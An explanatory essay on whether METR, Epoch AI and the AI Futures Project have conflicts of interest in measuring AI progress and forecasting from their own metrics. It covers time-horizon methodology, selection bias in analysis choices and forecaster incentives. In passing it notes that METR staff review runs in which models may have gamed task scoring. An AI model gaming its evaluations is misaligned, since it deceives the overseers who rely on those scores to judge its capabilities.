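# Conflicts of interest when the same groups measure AI progress and forecast it

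## Who measures AI progress and who forecasts from the measurements

Researchers track AI progress with *capability metrics*, which are numbers that summarise how AI systems perform on a set of tasks. Journalists, governments and AI companies closely watch the metrics produced by a few research groups, and some of these groups also publish forecasts based on them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what the most advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers are losing control of them. Epoch AI is a research organisation that gathers data on AI and combines many tests into a single index. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach particular milestones and takes much of its data from METR and Epoch.

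This overlap has raised the suspicion that a group that expects or fears fast progress might favour the design that produces the more striking *headline trend*. The headline trend is the single rate of improvement given in a publication's title, summary or main chart. How much such a preference could affect the trend depends on how much freedom the design leaves the group.

### How METR builds its trend

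METR's metric, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced it. The metric describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates with new results.

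METR starts by choosing a *task suite*, the set of tasks it uses to compute the metric. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 were software, security, machine-learning and reasoning tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research, and 66 were fragments of work lasting 1 to 30 seconds. In one of the shortest, a person picks the shell script out of four file names. In one of the longest, a programmer spends a working day making a financial simulation run faster. In choosing the tasks, the designer decides what counts as work. METR wanted self-contained tasks that a program could score. Kwa and colleagues note that this excludes tasks that involve other agents or surroundings that change on their own, and most tasks in which resources are scarce or a single mistake can ruin the job.

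METR then pays *baseliners*, professionals with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (This kind of average keeps one very slow attempt from dominating.) The choice of whose time counts matters a good deal. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR also chose to leave out failed attempts, which for the main group of tasks meant keeping 286 of roughly 460 attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

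Running the models also involves choices. A model needs a *scaffold*, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. A better scaffold can raise the score. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the set-up for each of two models and very little time on the others. They ran each model about eight times per task. METR now runs each model six times per task, and staff review the runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring. METR also chooses which models to test. It does not promise to cover every model, and it prioritizes evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI.

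With success rates and task lengths in hand, METR fits a curve for each model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and found that difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

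The 50% success threshold is itself a choice. At 80%, the horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter, although they doubled at nearly the same pace. The 50% rate is also an average across tasks of similar length, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

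Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the *doubling time*. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The designer chooses the shape of the curve, the models and the years. Linear growth fitted badly, and with only 12 leading models the team thought more flexible curves would fit noise. The choice of years had more effect. Using only models from 2023 onwards, and leaving out the very short tasks, gave 172 days.

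A calculation in the same paper shows that these decisions affect a forecast by very different amounts. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a month of human work, or 167 hours, would take about eight more doublings, which is 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by another 4.8 years. So an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor has little effect on the forecast, while one that affects weak and strong models differently can change it by years. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. Its annotators had apparently underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which lowered the weaker models' horizons most. The doubling time came out at about 70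 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

The paper concedes that the work "involved many somewhat arbitrary choices". These *analysis choices* are decisions that competent researchers could reasonably make differently. The team reran the calculation with other weightings and curve fits, with the best or worst baseliner's time, and without the eight-hour research tasks, and found the results largely robust. Most of these reruns used METR's own tasks and baseliners, so they are better evidence about the statistics than about the choice of work to measure.

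METR has since enlarged the suite, and the published doubling time has shortened. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

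### Where measuring meets forecasting

METR both measured and forecast AI progress in the paper that introduced the metric. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to estimate when AI could complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate. Their central estimate was mid-2029, or sooner if the pace of 2024 and 2025 held. They called the extrapolation naive and said it left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would last and whether it applied to real work. METR has also run a pilot forecasting study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

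Epoch AI also both measures AI progress and forecasts it, but it uses a different instrument, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and puts models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles METR's. A model's expected score on a benchmark is *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates good models from weak ones. METR bases difficulty on human working time, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' scores, solving for all three quantities together. Epoch's points therefore don't correspond to human time, and it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch chooses the benchmarks and, for the headline trend,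 where to divide the history. It begins its current trend line in September 2024, with the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), and reports a gain of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents simple forecasts of future capabilities and the detection of sudden accelerations as uses of its method. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration, it used four metrics, including its own index and METR's time horizon, and cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Views on extrapolation also differ within Epoch. Erdil argued in its newsletter (*What AI can currently do is not the story*, 2025) that forecasters need to understand why tasks are hard rather than simply extend past trends.

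The AI Futures Project depends on both groups. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of the four reasons was a switch to METR's enlarged task suite, and another was a shorter estimated doubling time, which was based partly on the new suite. METR's choice of tasks therefore affected a published forecast of when programming will be automated.

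That dependence has since weakened. By summer the AI Futures Project (2026) was combining three methods and giving the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. One reason it gave was that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. But the uplift figures also came partly from METR, from a study of software developers, and from a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR now lists on its technical staff.

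People also move between measuring AI progress and forecasting it. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on AI timelines the METR paper cites, held several posts at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving before joining METR, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Cotra and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project both commented on a draft of the 2025 paper. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, by then a METR employee, Cotra (2026) raised the figure to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from a METR report on Anthropic and wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Cotra had not worked on that report and said the opinions were personal, not METR's.

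### Conflicts, biases and stakes

A *conflict of interest* gives someone a reason to prefer one result, whether or not it changes their work. *Directional bias* is error in the results that leans consistently one way, unlike noise, which scatters in both. A group can have either without the other, so evidence of a motive tells us little about its errors. METR's practice of dropping failed baseline attempts is probably an example of bias without a conflict. On long tasks, where more than half of the attempts often fail, the times from successful attempts make the work look shorter than it is, and Kwa and colleagues think they may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement. If so, METR's numbers contain a directional bias opposite to the one its critics suspect.

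Interests can be financial or intellectual. Someone has a financial interest when money depends on the result, and an *intellectual stake* when something else does, such as a public prediction, a mission or a reputation. Cotra's forecast of 100 hours creates an intellectual stake, since her employer's own metric will help show whether it was right. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a note to its summer update that its forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their parameters, although they tried not to look at the results first. Intellectual stakes are harder to remove than financial ones. METR turns down funding from AI companies, but it can hardly hire experts on AI risk who have no opinion about how fast AI is progressing.

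Critics suspect four pressures toward finding fast progress. The first is METR's mission to publish evidence about AI's capabilities and risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", since a fast trend makes the warning more urgent. The second may be funding, because METR depends on donations and donors who worry about AI might give more when the charts worry them. The third is attention. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of METR's chart. The fourth is reputation, because researchers who have publicly predicted rapid progress would look better if the trend continued.

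### What a "striking" trend is

All of these suspicions concern a trend that is more striking than the facts warrant, but "striking" can mean steep, smooth or alarming. A steep trend has a short doubling time. In a smooth trend, every model is close to the line. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the word in this second sense when it calls METR's result "a strikingly clear trend line", and it treats the clarity as a sign that the metric captures something real. A trend is alarming because of what it implies. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported a "striking exponential trend" and a mood that had gone from feverish to panicked.

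The choice of years and models mostly affects how steep a trend is. Its smoothness depends on having suitable tasks for every generation of models. How alarming it is depends on the subject, since rapid gains in AI research, unlike rapid gains in bookkeeping, raise the prospect of AI improving itself. A trend can also become less smooth while staying about as steep. When METR (2026) moved to its larger suite in January, keeping the old estimates for the three earliest models, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the points fitted the line slightly less well.

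METR first had nine models from 2023 and 2024. Their horizons doubled about every six months, or every three months for the 2024 models alone, with very wide error bars. The team then wrote the 66 very short tasks so that it could measure models as old as GPT-2, and the 2025 headline figure became seven months. METR left the faster number in an appendix, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted a steep trend, but not against the suspicion that it wanted a smooth one, because the longer series also gave it a firmer trend line to show.

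## How an incentive can tilt a measurement without dishonesty

These pressures can affect a result without anyone falsifying it. Researchers make dozens of decisions between designing a task and publishing a doubling time, and a preference for one outcome can sway several of them while each remains defensible.

### From the choice of tasks to the headline

A group chooses what to measure before it has any data. A group that worries about AI improving itself has a good reason to measure programming and machine-learning research. But programs can check many of the answers in these fields, and AI companies can train models using those checks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such training may explain the faster growth since 2024. A group could therefore choose a subject for its importance and still get an unusually steep trend.

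Kwa and colleagues partly tested for this. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" real work, such as a resource that can run out or an opponent that exploits mistakes. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as quickly. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. But the test covered a limited range of messiness. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while the team thought writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

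Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how choosing an analysis once the data are in can mislead researchers who are trying to be honest. They write *T*(*y*; *φ*) for the result of analysing data *y* with a set of choices *φ*, such as which cases to exclude. Some researchers fix *φ* in advance. Others go fishing, running many analyses and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken think the usual practice is a third, *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), in which the choices depend on the data. The researchers run one analysis, but they would have run a different and equally sensible one if the data had looked different. Because they tried only one, they don't feel that they have selected anything.

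One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the effect was not statistically significant on the questionnaire scale used in Denmark. The researchers noticed that two of the questions worked poorly with Americans and dropped them, and the effect became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that dropping the questions may have made perfect sense. They object that the decision depended on the data, so the significance test no longer meant what it appeared to mean.

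METR also had results in view when it chose its method. Kwa and colleagues explain that they used reruns with alternative methods to help choose the final one. At least one of their choices made a fast trend less likely to appear. Giving models partial credit would have captured more information from the eight-hour research tasks, but the team thought it would probably overstate the rate of growth and kept pass-or-fail scoring in the main analysis. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges "judgement calls" about human working times and estimates that other conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. METR considered consistency most important, and a factor that applies equally to every model has little effect on a forecast.

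Gelman and Loken add that flexible analysis does much less harm where real differences are large and measurement errors are small. METR's exponential curve accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizons, so flexible analysis could hardly have produced the growth. It could have changed the slope somewhat, and it could have made the trend look tidier if researchers assumed that the smoothest of several possible lines was the best measured.

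A preference can also affect how hard people look for mistakes. A team rechecks its code after a surprising result that nobody wanted, but puts a welcome one in the draft. Even if mistakes are equally common in both directions, more of those that produce welcome results then survive. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) discussed a mistake METR had recently fixed in its regularization, a setting that restrains the fitted curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so the mistake had made progress look faster than it was. The correction was a *result against interest*, a finding that weakens the publisher's own cause or earlier claim. Publishing it is some evidence of good faith, but it can't show whether METR would have caught an equally large mistake in the other direction sooner.

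Kwa and colleagues also questioned a fast result. When SWE-bench Verified produced a doubling time of about 70 days, they paid people to do six of its tasks. Four of these were labeled "less than 15 minutes", and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so the team had good reason to distrust the faster trend. This check counts against the suspicion that METR wants a steep trend, but not against the suspicion that it wants agreement with its own figure.

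The team then decides which result to put in the headline. As the previous section described, METR chose a seven-month doubling time over faster figures for shorter periods. The team also chooses which milestone to forecast, which can make a trend more alarming without making it steeper. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, and partly because of an earlier argument that an AI that could do a month's work across many fields could found companies and make scientific discoveries. A forecast of when AI could do three days' work would have used the same slope but attracted less notice.

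Finally, a group can stop updating a metric that has become dull, often for a good reason. When models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores can't rise much further, and Kwa and colleagues point out that benchmarks are reaching this state increasingly quickly. But a metric can also flatten because progress has slowed. If a group habitually replaces flat metrics with ones that still have room to rise, readers will mostly see rising lines. They can't detect the habit from the published charts alone, because they would need to know what the group stopped measuring and why.

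### How much selection alone could do

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the true doubling time is 7 months, and a team can analyse its data in eight equally defensible ways. Each gives the right answer on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, or 0.7 months. (METR's 95% interval of about 19% either side corresponds to a similar standard deviation, but it reflects the limited sample of tasks and runs, not disagreement between methods.) If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the eight results will on average be 1.42 standard deviations below the truth. A team that always published the fastest would therefore report

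$$7 - 1.42 \times 0.7 \approx 6.0 \text{ months.}$$

But eight analyses of the same data would not be independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, three quarters of the variance comes from error that all eight share, and choosing among them doesn't change that error. The remaining error has half the original standard deviation, so the fastest result averages about 6.5 months. With a correlation of 0.95, the fastest result averages 6.8 months.

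A time horizon must double about 7.4 times (log₂ 167) to grow from 1 hour to 167 hours. That takes about 52 months at 7 months per doubling and about 44 months at 6.0, so selecting the fastest of eight independent analyses brings the forecast date forward by about 7 months. If the analyses have the correlation of 0.75, selecting the fastest brings the date forward by a little under 4 months.

A team can produce this kind of effect without comparing eight results if it rechecks only the results that look wrong. Suppose it accepts any doubling time of 7 months or less and reworks any longer one until it is 7 months or less. If each attempt has an independent error, the published figure will average 6.4 months.

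In this example, selection shortens the doubling time by at most about 14%. Considering more analyses adds little, since the fastest of 20 independent ones would still average 5.7 months. A bias of this size would be hard to notice, because it would have moved the forecast by a fraction of METR's 80% interval for the arrival of month-long tasks, which was about two years wide. But selection among analyses like these could not make slow growth look fast. The numbers are only an illustration, because outsiders don't know how many analyses METR considered or how closely the errors in them agreed. The example also leaves out the choice of tasks, which could shift all eight results in the same direction and produce a larger bias.

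### When the measurer also forecasts

A group that publishes a forecast of its own metric has a stake in the forecast being right. It also has unusual control over the test, because it decides which models to run, which tasks to add and when a measurement is reliable enough to publish. The AI Futures Project has a stake in its forecasts too, but it can't change METR's measurements.

METR, Cotra's employer, designed the measure used to score Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra first forecast 24 because growth might have sped up, and later forecast more than 100. Both forecasts were above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement, so METR needed longer tasks before anyone could score them properly. Its choice of tasks would affect the score, though nothing here suggests that anyone adjusted the tasks to suit a forecast.

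A stake in a forecast can favor fast or slow results, depending on what was predicted. Someone who predicted slow progress has a reason to welcome slow results, whatever their employer's mission. Cotra had an interest in the January forecast proving right but was willing to call it an underestimate. Doing so was consistent with any interest in showing that AI progress was alarming.

### Why reputation can reward either caution or boldness

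Economists have studied a simpler case, in which forecasters care about their reputation but can't influence the outcome. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), *The strategy of professional forecasting*, each forecaster combines what everybody already believes with some private evidence. An honest forecast is the weighted average

$$h = ws + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}.$$

Here *μ* is the common expectation, *s* is what the forecaster's private evidence points to, and *ν* and *τ* are their respective precisions. If everyone expects a doubling time of 7 months, a forecaster's own evidence points to 5, and the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 6 months.

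Now suppose the forecaster wants to appear well informed, and the audience assumes forecasts are honest. If the forecaster announces 6, the audience can work out that the private evidence pointed to 5. But the forecaster thinks the truth is probably nearer 6, so evidence pointing to 5 will probably look poor. The forecaster would rather appear to have had evidence pointing to 6, and so announces 6.5, as an honest person with that evidence would. In general, the weight on private evidence falls from *w* to *w*², and the forecast moves toward what everyone already believed.

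That trick doesn't work on an audience that understands it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then stop leaning toward the common view but become less informative. In one version of their model, forecasters say only "high" or "low". The pull toward the common view also depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Those who do know have a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed people depart from the common view more often, and a bold forecast makes a forecaster look like one of them. A group that designs a metric and sees the results first might well have this confidence in its own ability.

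A contest with one prize also encourages boldness. If everyone clusters near 7 months, a person who is right at 7 has to share the credit, while one who is right at 5 may have it alone. Moving slightly away from an honest forecast costs little accuracy and reduces the competition. When many forecasters reason this way, the weight on private evidence in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model becomes

$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+4\nu\tau}-\tau}{2\nu},$$

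which is always larger than the honest weight. With equally reliable evidence it is about 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the forecaster in the example announces about 5.8 months.

Competition for publicity can make forecasts differ even when nobody has private evidence. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assume that a forecaster's pay falls with the squared error and rises with the publicity for being right, which is shared among everyone who made the same correct forecast. If only accuracy counts, all forecasters announce the expected value, but if only publicity counts, they spread out until the number predicting each outcome is proportional to its probability. The model also predicts that the forecasters who need publicity most will deviate furthest from the consensus.

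To test this, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who had most to gain from being noticed, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Forecasters at industrial companies, who mainly advised their own managers, differed by 0.37. But the independents may simply have had different information or more confidence. *Biased Surveys* (2023), by Gemmi and Valchev, supports a strategic explanation. They found that professional forecasters overreacted to their own information and underreacted to information everyone had, but not in data where strategic incentives were absent.

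In Laster and colleagues' study, the type of employer explained about a tenth of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the consensus, but less than one percent of the variation in whether they were above or below it. The second result matters more for METR because it implies that a wish for publicity predicts forecasts further from the consensus, not forecasts that lean toward fast progress. A credible finding that AI progress had stalled might attract as much attention as a finding that its pace had doubled.

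Something else has to determine the direction of the bias. One possibility is what Laster and colleagues call the "Rolodex hypothesis": a forecaster can profit, without being right, from being the person reporters always call for the optimistic or the pessimistic view. Another is a wish to influence the audience's decisions. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) set that wish aside, but *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines bias with reputation and contests in one model. METR's mission gives it a wish to influence decisions, and its control of the metric violates the theory's assumption that forecasters can't affect the outcome. The basic theory therefore describes METR's incentives as a forecaster better than its opportunities to affect the result as a measurer.

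### What each pressure predicts

Each pressure should leave a different pattern in the published record. Some of these patterns involve a forecast's *signed error*, which shows whether the forecast predicted faster or slower progress than actually occurred.

| Pressure | Published trend | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mission, donors or attention favour fast progress | Outsiders tend to find slower trends, and later corrections tend to lengthen the doubling time | Too fast, especially on other groups' metrics |
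| Reputation for accuracy, with a trusting audience | New figures stay close to old ones | Too close to the prevailing view |
| Competition to be the one who was right | Surprising figures in both directions | Too far from the prevailing view, on either side |
| A role as the voice of fast progress | Steep figures get the most prominence | Always on the fast side of the consensus |
| A forecast already on record | Measurements drift toward the forecast | Accurate on the group's own metric, less so on others |
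| A liking for tidy trends | Points fit the line better than in other reasonable analyses | Error ranges too narrow |
| Flexible analysis with no preferred result | Outsiders find both faster and slower trends | Error ranges too narrow, with no consistent lean |

Several of these pressures can act on the same group in opposite directions. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast was that AI would be able to do month-long tasks in mid-2029. If progress then ran faster than that, METR's mission would give it a reason to report the acceleration prominently, while wanting to have been right would give it a reason to prefer a figure closer to the old trend. Wanting to protect a reputation for care would also be a reason to prefer the old trend, at least until the evidence became overwhelming. If the opposing pressures were about equally strong, the published number could be nearly right, but that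 would not prove that the pressures were absent.

Honest work can also produce similar patterns when the world is changing. If AI progress accelerates, new data will shorten the estimated doubling time even without bias. Corrections to old data are a better test, because they change the estimate while the facts stay the same. Forecasts that turn out too slow don't prove excessive caution either. As Ottaviani and Sørensen point out, an honest forecaster gives some weight to the common expectation and so tends to forecast too low when the outcome is surprisingly high. They instead test whether the signed error correlates with the forecast. This test needs many forecasts, and there are still few on METR's metric. It also needs an independent measure of the outcome, because a metric that exaggerated progress would make a forecast of rapid progress look accurate.

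## The case that mission and attention favour steep trends

A metric that exaggerated progress would make forecasts of rapid progress look accurate, and some critics think METR's time horizon does exaggerate. Nathan Witkin makes the case in detail in *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer essay that also describes how widely people share the chart. Witkin argues that the human timings behind the chart are too poor to support any real conclusion, and suggests that experts accepted it anyway because it gave "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative".

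### Who timed the tasks

Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, METR's collection of software problems. To measure how long people take on them, its designers recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff, who made 563 attempts. The 2025 paper used 97 of the tasks and 286 successful attempts, so Witkin puts the average at around three successful attempts per task, though it was nearly four for the tasks whose times METR didn't estimate itself. Witkin considers the sample far too small and too closely connected to METR to show how long tasks take humans in general.

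METR paid the baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for everyone who succeeded and another for the fastest person. The speed bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all the baseliners spent on the task. Witkin objects that people paid by the hour earn more by working slowly, and that most of the baseliners could not expect to win the speed bonus.

Working slowly raised a baseliner's expected pay only if the extra wages exceeded the expected loss of the speed bonus. If a task takes four hours on average and the rate is $80 an hour, the bonus is $320. An extra hour earns $80, so it pays only if it lowers the chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. Someone with little hope of finishing first would therefore gain by slowing down, as Witkin says. But Kwa and colleagues write that the scheme also encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up, because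 they could then move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

Witkin's best evidence that the times are too long comes from METR itself. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers. METR's staff also watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes that a task listed at five hours might take an engineer with the right expertise only one hour. In that case, METR would be overstating how much skilled labour an AI system can replace.

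### Which flaws would steepen the trend

Readers of an earlier version of the essay replied that if all the times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but the doubling time is still right. Witkin answers that the errors are uneven. Unevenness is the right thing to examine, and some of the flaws produce much more uneven errors than others.

The pay scheme probably affects the level of the measured horizons. Hourly pay and the speed bonus both grow in proportion to a task's length, so a baseliner has about the same reason to stretch a short task by a quarter as a long one. But METR's own staff timed the tasks of under a minute, using software that excluded time spent on general instructions. If only the contractors' times are too long, the horizons of recent models are inflated while those of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are not, and the trend since 2019 looks too steep.

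The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and that of OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, a difference of about 11.7 doublings. If the contractors took twice as long as they should have, one of those doublings disappears and the doubling time rises by about 9%. If they took five times as long, it rises by about 25%. That bias would be real, but it can't explain the speed of recent growth. When METR left out the tasks its staff had timed and used only models from 2023 onwards, the doubling time was shorter.

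Witkin has a different reason for expecting a shallower trend. A better sample would include more specialists, who might finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones hardly any faster. The few measurements available show the opposite pattern. On three issues in METR's code that took the maintainers 5 minutes, contractors were 14 to 19 times slower. On one that took 20 minutes, they were 5 to 6 times slower, though the contractor's solution was poor. The pattern is similar for the tasks METR timed from the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The test's annotators had estimated how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. METR's baseliners took about eight times the estimate on the easiest tasks but only a tenth longer than the estimate on tasks of one to four hours.

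Replacing contractors with people who know the code would probably reduce the measured times most for short tasks. Weak models would then lose a larger share of their time horizon than strong ones, making the trend steeper. Leaving out the time baseliners spent reading instructions would have the same effect, since it makes up a larger share of the time on short tasks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from about ten tasks and the annotators were guessing. But Witkin only presumes how specialists would perform, and has no timings to support his version.

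Two other flaws are more likely to make the trend too steep. One is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's answers during training. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public problems but no public solutions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that this could affect the slope because later models' training data can contain more of the tasks than earlier models' did.

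The contributor tested this by repeating METR's analysis with only the private tasks, and at first found that AI would reach month-long tasks in 2039, about a decade later than METR's estimate. Researchers from METR pointed out that this version had dropped every task of under a minute, and therefore every model from before 2023, which left very little data. With the short tasks restored, the date was only half a year later than METR's on the long trend and two years later on the trend since GPT-4o. Contamination may therefore explain some of the recent speed, though the difference could also be due to chance because there are only 32 private tasks.

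The other flaw is in how METR timed the longest tasks. Nobody had completed the contributor's own task under METR's conditions, so METR relied on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor reported it honestly but was uneasy about the arrangement, and noticed that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one. Leaving out all the tasks with estimated times made almost no difference in 2025, perhaps because the models failed most of them, but these tasks matter more as models improve. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), conceded that most of the longer tasks have no baselines and that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

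An error at that end of the scale has a large effect on a short trend. The horizon doubled 3.7 times between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at about 9 minutes, and o3 in April 2025. If METR had overrated the long tasks and made o3's horizon look twice as long as it was, the horizon would really have doubled only 2.7 times, and the doubling time over those months would be more than a third longer. The same error would lengthen the doubling time since 2019 by only about 9%.

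Kwa also mentions a bias that Witkin doesn't discuss. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and machines, but Kwa accepts that there may be selection bias. Suppose two kinds of work each take a person ten hours, and AI systems can almost do one but are nowhere near doing the other. A designer who looks for tasks within reach will include the first, and horizons will then rise faster than they would on a random sample of ten-hour work. METR has a practical reason to choose this way, since a task that no model can do for a decade can't be used to measure progress during that decade. This may be the most plausible way for sensible decisions to produce a steep trend.

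### How much is only noise

Small samples of baseliners mostly add noise. Witkin correctly points out that METR calculated its confidence interval by resampling tasks and model runs while treating the human times as fixed, but METR checked the human times separately. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor, based on how much baseliners' times varied, and the forecast date barely moved. Random errors largely cancel out across so many tasks of such different lengths.

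They cancel out less in a narrow range of task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that decided the ranking of leading models for much of 2025. METR's wide intervals for individual models reflect this. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. The chart is therefore a poor guide to whether one new model beats another, even if the long-term trend is sound.

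In the comments on the essay at Transformer, a reader argued that the chart must contain some information and asked Witkin to make specific predictions. Witkin replied that "the proper update is zero", meaning that nobody should change their views because of the chart, though Witkin accepted that it was decent evidence that AI was getting better at software engineering. This goes too far, because the horizon grew about 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3. The largest gap METR found between contractors and its own engineers was 18-fold, and if o3's horizon were too long by that much, it would still have grown about 180-fold.

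Witkin made a better argument in the same exchange, after the reader cited METR's finding that horizons grow similarly in other fields. Witkin answered that the benchmarks in those fields share METR's weaknesses, since annotators guessed many of the task times and AI companies train their models for all of the tests. If so, the benchmarks' agreement with METR's trend confirms it less than it seems to.

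### The result that METR didn't lead with

Witkin comes closest to an argument about motive when discussing the messier tasks. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR said messiness captures some of the difference between its tasks and real work, so Witkin sees "a strong case" for making the results on these tasks the headline. Witkin adds that if METR had done so, the benchmark "would not have had the impact that it did".

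The second point is surely right, but the 30% figure describes the level of performance rather than how fast it improved. Success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by the same amount in the messier and tidier groups. The figure also partly reflects task length, because the messier tasks tended to be longer. Once Kwa and colleagues allowed for length, each additional messy feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Even this may overstate the effect, because the researchers chose features they expected current models to struggle with.

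They also found that making a task messier can slow people down but help a model. In one experiment, they took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of its attempts instead of 34%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, failed to find them and guessed. The vaguer question made it search more widely.

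Which result deserved the headline depends on the question. A manager deciding whether to hand over an engineer's work in 2025 needed the 30%, while someone preparing for the AI systems of 2028 needed the rate of improvement. METR had a good reason to lead with the trend, because its mission is about the risks of future systems. A wish for attention would have led it to the same choice, so we can't tell from the choice which motive was at work.

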